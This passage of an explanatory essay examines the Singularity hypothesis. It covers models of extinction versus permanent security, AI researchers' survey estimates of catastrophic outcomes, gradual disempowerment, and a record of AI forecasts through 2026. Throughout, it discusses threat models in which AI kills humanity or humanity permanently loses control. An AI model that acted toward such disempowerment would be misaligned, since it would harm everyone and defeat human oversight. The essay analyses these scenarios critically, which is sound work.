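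The writer Tim Urban popularized a related argument in *The AI Revolution: Our Immortality or Extinction* (2015), which drew on Bostrom. He pictured each species walking along a beam and eventually falling off one side, into extinction. With advanced technology, a species might instead fall off the other side, into a state so secure that it never dies out. If both falls are permanent and no species can stay on the beam forever, every species ends up either extinct or permanently secure.

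The mathematics of this is simple. Suppose that in each century humanity has a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 4 percent chance of becoming permanently secure. The possible futures then divide as follows:

| Time from now | Extinct | Permanently secure | Still in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 10 centuries | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 50 centuries | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| In the end | 20% | 80% | 0% |

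So the world eventually leaves the middle, but that could take thousands of years. The third claim would hold soon after superintelligence arrives only if AI raised these chances enormously. If they were 10 and 40 percent a century, the world would have a 50 percent chance of leaving the middle in the first hundred years.

The argument also has a gap, because "secure" in the model means only that people survive. A lasting dictatorship would be secure, and so would a dull, unequal world that nobody can change. People either survive or go extinct, but survival covers almost every kind of life, from the best to the barely tolerable.

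A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that any AI able to cure all diseases and take people into space could probably also kill everyone. That is a good reason to think powerful AI makes both extremes possible. But the reader expected that either we die or little changes, and thought most of our chance of survival came from AI never becoming superhuman.

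### Outcomes that fit neither extreme

Some outcomes between utopia and catastrophe are ruled out by the definition of catastrophe. Grba notes that Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks counted a failure to reach technological maturity, or to spread beyond the Earth, as an existential disaster. On that definition, a fair and sustainable society that never made much more technological progress would be in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. If catastrophe means a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and that potential is astronomical, then nearly every modest future is a catastrophe. This makes the third claim easier to defend but much less alarming, since "catastrophe" would include some futures that most people alive today would gladly accept.

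In the ordinary sense of "utopia" and "catastrophe", an outcome can be mixed. The same technology can be a utopia for its owners and a disaster for the people it replaces, and adding up the gains and losses would not show how either group fares. Grba criticizes Russell and others for writing as if humans had a single set of interests that an AI could either serve or act against. If interests conflict, an AI that serves some people perfectly may harm others.

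Power could also concentrate in a few hands while everybody lives. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports that almost all of the foreign policy experts surveyed agreed that AI laboratories were already gaining power relative to governments. If the trend continued, people might have excellent medicine but no real say in government. Someone who expects either utopia or catastrophe could call that a catastrophe if it were permanent, and many people would agree, but it is very different from what Soares predicts.

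*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of human power that doesn't require any AI to plot against people. It starts from the same weakening incentives as *The Intelligence Curse*, but adds that culture may also stop serving people, and that losses in one area speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers may pay for laws that suit them. David Krueger, a co-author, told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy.

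Kulveit and his colleagues consider a complete loss of human influence an existential catastrophe if people can't reverse it. Their argument therefore counts against a single turning point more than against a catastrophic outcome. But the process could take decades, bringing cheaper goods and better health along with the loss of influence, and people could stop it partway. A society that kept AI out of its courts and parliament but let it run the economy might remain between utopia and catastrophe for a long time.

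Change may also come as a series of shocks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one event ends or disempowers humanity, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions such as cyberattacks, manipulation and economic upheaval wear down a society until it can no longer absorb the next one. The shocks add up if people don't recover between them. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and experienced forecasters about an AI disaster that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. A disaster at that threshold would kill more than 800 million people, more than any event in history, but about 7.5 billion would survive and could rebuild.

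### What do AI researchers expect?

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks them to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 percent among five descriptions of "the overall impact of this" on humanity in the long run. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results of 2,704 responses from October 2023, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the medians for 2016:

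| Long-run impact on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

In a 2023 survey, researchers on average gave the two extremes a combined probability of only 32 percent, and gave neutral outcomes 21 percent. Even the 32 percent overstates support for the third claim, because the survey's example of an "extremely good" outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, which falls well short of utopia. The survey question assumed machines that beat people at every task, which is close to the second claim of the Singularity hypothesis, so the researchers did not give the extremes a low probability merely because they expected AI to stay weak.

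According to AI Impacts, few of the researchers were confident optimists or pessimists, so the averages don't just reflect a split between people certain of utopia and people certain of disaster. Of the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, approves of this uncertainty but writes that expecting a middling or neutral outcome "makes little sense". It is hard to see how machines that outdo people at everything could leave human life much as it was, but "more or less neutral" can also mean that large gains and large losses roughly cancel out. The format probably affected the answers too, because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five boxes, and someone who has no idea may put 20 in each. The neutral box got almost exactly 20.

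Respondents gave more pessimistic answers when AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That mean is well above the 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes, even though the 9 percent was conditional on the machines existing. Perhaps some respondents did not consider a permanent loss of power extremely bad, or gave disaster a lower probability when they had to divide the total among five outcomes.

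AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) says the median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. About half of the researchers gave at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave at least 25 percent. Hanania reports that another quarter gave 1 percent or less. Only 10 percent of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

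In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 percent expected the long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4 percent somewhat negative and 9.7 percent extremely negative. The other 22.4 percent chose neither a good nor a bad effect, which is close to the neutral share in 2023. The two figures measure different things, though, since Cybernews counted people while AI Impacts averaged the probabilities researchers gave.

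Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average, three times the researchers' figure. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Some of them had never encountered the arguments for the two extremes, so their opinions may be weak evidence about those arguments.

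In the surveys, most AI researchers take both utopia and catastrophe seriously but put most of the probability on outcomes in between.

### Heaven, hell and science fiction

Critics attribute the popularity of the two extremes to their resemblance to religious stories of a last age in which humanity is saved or damned. The Singularity and these stories share the arrival of a superior being, eternal life for the faithful, and destruction as the alternative. Grba calls the Singularity an eschatological vision (one about the end of the world) and repeats the joke that it is "the rapture of the geeks". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

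Science fiction, which Vinge also wrote, is the other suspected source. Grba argues that generations of engineers took their ideas from novels, and that fiction about AI is a poor guide to the future because its authors write it as drama. Stories about modest effects, such as living standards rising by 2 percent a year while customer service gets worse, would not sell.

Defenders reply that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Assuming that it does is called the genetic fallacy. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard read it shortly before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs were later built, so dismissing them as science fiction would have been a mistake. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are arguments, so a critic has to find a false premise in them, whether or not they resemble the Book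 of Revelation.

The reply works for arguments but not for intuitions, because if people find a story of salvation or doom compelling regardless of the evidence, the fact that many believe it is poor evidence that it is true. The suspicion is therefore weakest against the claim that AI could kill everyone, for which Yudkowsky and others have given detailed reasons that people can dispute. It is strongest against the claim that outcomes between utopia and catastrophe are unlikely, which many writers assume without giving a reason.

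## Can the hypothesis be tested, and how have its predictions fared?

Khlaaf objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be false. This objection applies to the whole hypothesis, not only to its two endings. "AI will one day drive its own progress" isn't falsifiable, because someone who believes it in 2100 can still say that the day hasn't come yet. Adding a date solves this problem only if people agree on what is supposed to happen by then.

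### Undefined terms

When Eden and his colleagues began to study the Singularity, they found that writers disagreed about what would cause it, whether it was an event or a period, and whether the superintelligent beings would be machines or enhanced people. Eden doubted that the idea was coherent until he found the three elements that careful accounts share. He thinks the film versions, which he calls "pulp" singularities, are not scientific hypotheses. Serious writers reject the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films, but critics often attack such plots as if they were the theory.

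This is a good reason to choose better targets, but it doesn't make the careful versions testable. In Eden's account, superintelligence lies beyond the range where IQ scores mean anything, so the usual measure would no longer work if the claim came true. Grba argues that "AGI", "superintelligence" and "singularity" are vague enough to leave room for unfounded claims. He also objects that Bostrom explains how a superintelligence might take over but not how it would come to exist. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom gives an equation for its growth, though the equation starts with a system that already helps to improve itself.

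Definitions make a large difference to forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. He gave no criterion, so his claim can't be tested.

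### An observation for and against each claim

The three claims become easier to test if advocates and critics agree in advance on what would count:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI drives its own progress, which speeds up | A company's AI does nearly all its research, and its software improves faster each year on the same chips | With AI doing nearly all the research, progress slows down year after year |
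| AI becomes vastly superior in every domain | AI beats the best human teams at slow, hard-to-check work, such as developing medicines, soon after it does so in mathematics | Ten years after AI takes over its own development, people are still better at some important kinds of work |
| The outcome is a utopia or a catastrophe | Within a few decades of superintelligence, nearly everyone flourishes, or humanity has died out or permanently lost control | A century after superintelligence arrives, life is better in some ways and worse in others |

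The periods of ten and a hundred years are arbitrary, but without some time limit there could never be evidence against a claim. The claim about outcomes is the hardest to test because the evidence would come only after superintelligence exists, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to record it.

One sceptic, El Louadi (2025), named observations that should have appeared if an intelligence explosion were under way. He wrote that November, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, that there had been "exactly zero instances" of sustained self-improvement, that progress had not suddenly accelerated, and that each gain was costing more.

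A year later, no AI has developed its successor without people, so he is still right about the strict version of self-improvement. His evidence on the other two points is weak. He calculated the smooth line in his chart from growth in training computing power and an existing formula that links computing power to performance, rather than directly from test results, so it would have stayed smooth even if better research had sped progress up. Epoch AI and METR have since found acceleration in measured results.

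On costs, he compared yearly research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains must shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100 percent. Rising costs are also compatible with an explosion, as long as r stays above 1.

### Dates that came too early

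The best-known advocates of the Singularity did give dates:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | The Singularity comes in 2021 | Wrong |
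| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045 | Open |

Good's failed prediction is only mild evidence against his theory, because he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not, and someone who gives predictions a 60 percent chance should be wrong four times in ten. Vinge's forecast is more useful because it would be wrong if the predicted event came too early or too late.

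Recent enthusiasts have also tended to predict advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, of which five had come due by mid-August. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

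Five forecasts are a small sample, and the site chooses the most prominent ones, which are likely to be the boldest. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI was writing practically all of the company's code. That is only one company, but it suggests the prediction about code was wrong mainly about the date.

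### Dates that came too late

Sceptics and neutral experts have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, predicted some of the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still predicted too little. The leaders of AI companies predicted slightly too much, and Todd calculates that anyone who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

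The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Few people predicted this kind of progress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

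Forecasters had underestimated AI at school-level competitions too. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. AI won gold that July. A forecaster who had said 23 percent would also have thought it unlikely, but the result favours that forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of ten.

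Political advisers made the same kind of mistake. GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that two of President Trump's AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, then declared that the forecasts of imminent AGI had been wrong. Progress sped up soon afterwards.

These errors are less independent than they look. Todd attributes his own slow forecasts largely to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so people who had expected a return to the older, slower trend were wrong about one test after another. Because these errors share a cause, they are weak evidence that the same people would misjudge a different question, such as the value of r.

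Forecasters who expected slow change in the economy have so far been right. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Observer calls the consumer market for AI agents lacklustre and reports disappointing results from a shopping service that OpenAI tested with Walmart.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at political forecasting is close to being settled. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who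 had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people withdraws that view. The forecaster works with a company that builds such agents, and warns that the tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict contests. Matching human forecasters does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but a clear AI lead over human teams would count against it.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

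The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, has published dated forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow how its views change. Its scenario put full automation of coding in 2027, which the group considered one of the most likely years. Its median dates, by which it thought full automation as likely as not, were later. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives medians from 2028 to 2033 and ranges from 2026 to beyond 2050. In December 2025, the group added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

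| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians from 2028 to 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

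The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is reached when the company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

In December 2025 the group also moved its date for superintelligence to 2034. In The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and Marcus called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". In February the group estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as it had expected. By November it thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

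Forecasters can reasonably move a date when the evidence changes, as long as they keep the old date on the record. These revisions went in both directions, as one would expect if the forecasters were following the evidence. But a forecast that moves from about 2030 to 2027 in less than a year can't be precise.

Others have been rethinking their dates too. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research in what could become a runaway loop. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 percent. He agrees that dates should be earlier but worries that some people are overreacting, and he thinks many of them are only now taking in facts that AI companies announced months earlier.

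### What the forecasters treat as evidence

The AI Futures Project first relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this method's weaknesses huge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. They therefore turned to how much AI speeds up programmers and to AI companies' revenue.

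In November the main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from it that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, and uses that figure in several forecasting methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending what staff say about how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's own model gives February 2027, counting only the runs that reproduce the 1.7-fold speed-up.

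The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures. In August, even the settings used by Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. So either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Suppose METR would arrive at a figure like this 80 percent of the time if the speed-up were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who began at 4 percent should then give the speed-up a 14 percent chance. If METR would arrive at such a figure only 2 percent of the time when the speed-up was not real, that chance would be 63 percent. Lifland and colleagues can reply that they never fully trusted their model and had other evidence, but they reached no strong conclusion about why it had failed.

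Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures, which show only a small rise in the pace of progress, strengthened the case of critics who doubt a runaway intelligence explosion. These critics point out that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue, and that AI looks more capable in simulated tests than in data on real work.

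The dates mostly concern the claim that AI will drive its own progress. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They describe this as automating all white-collar work, which excludes surgery, construction and most other physical work. The forecast also assumes that gains in AI research carry over to other fields quickly, which Reed denies.

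Forecasts about the outcome are the vaguest. Christiano said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier even among people worried about AI. Christiano's forecast has a date, but since "reasonable" could mean 5 percent or 40, six months without such a disaster would hardly count against it. Lifland fears that humanity may lose control of its future within three to 12 months. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. *AI 2027* has two endings, and humanity dies out in only one of them.
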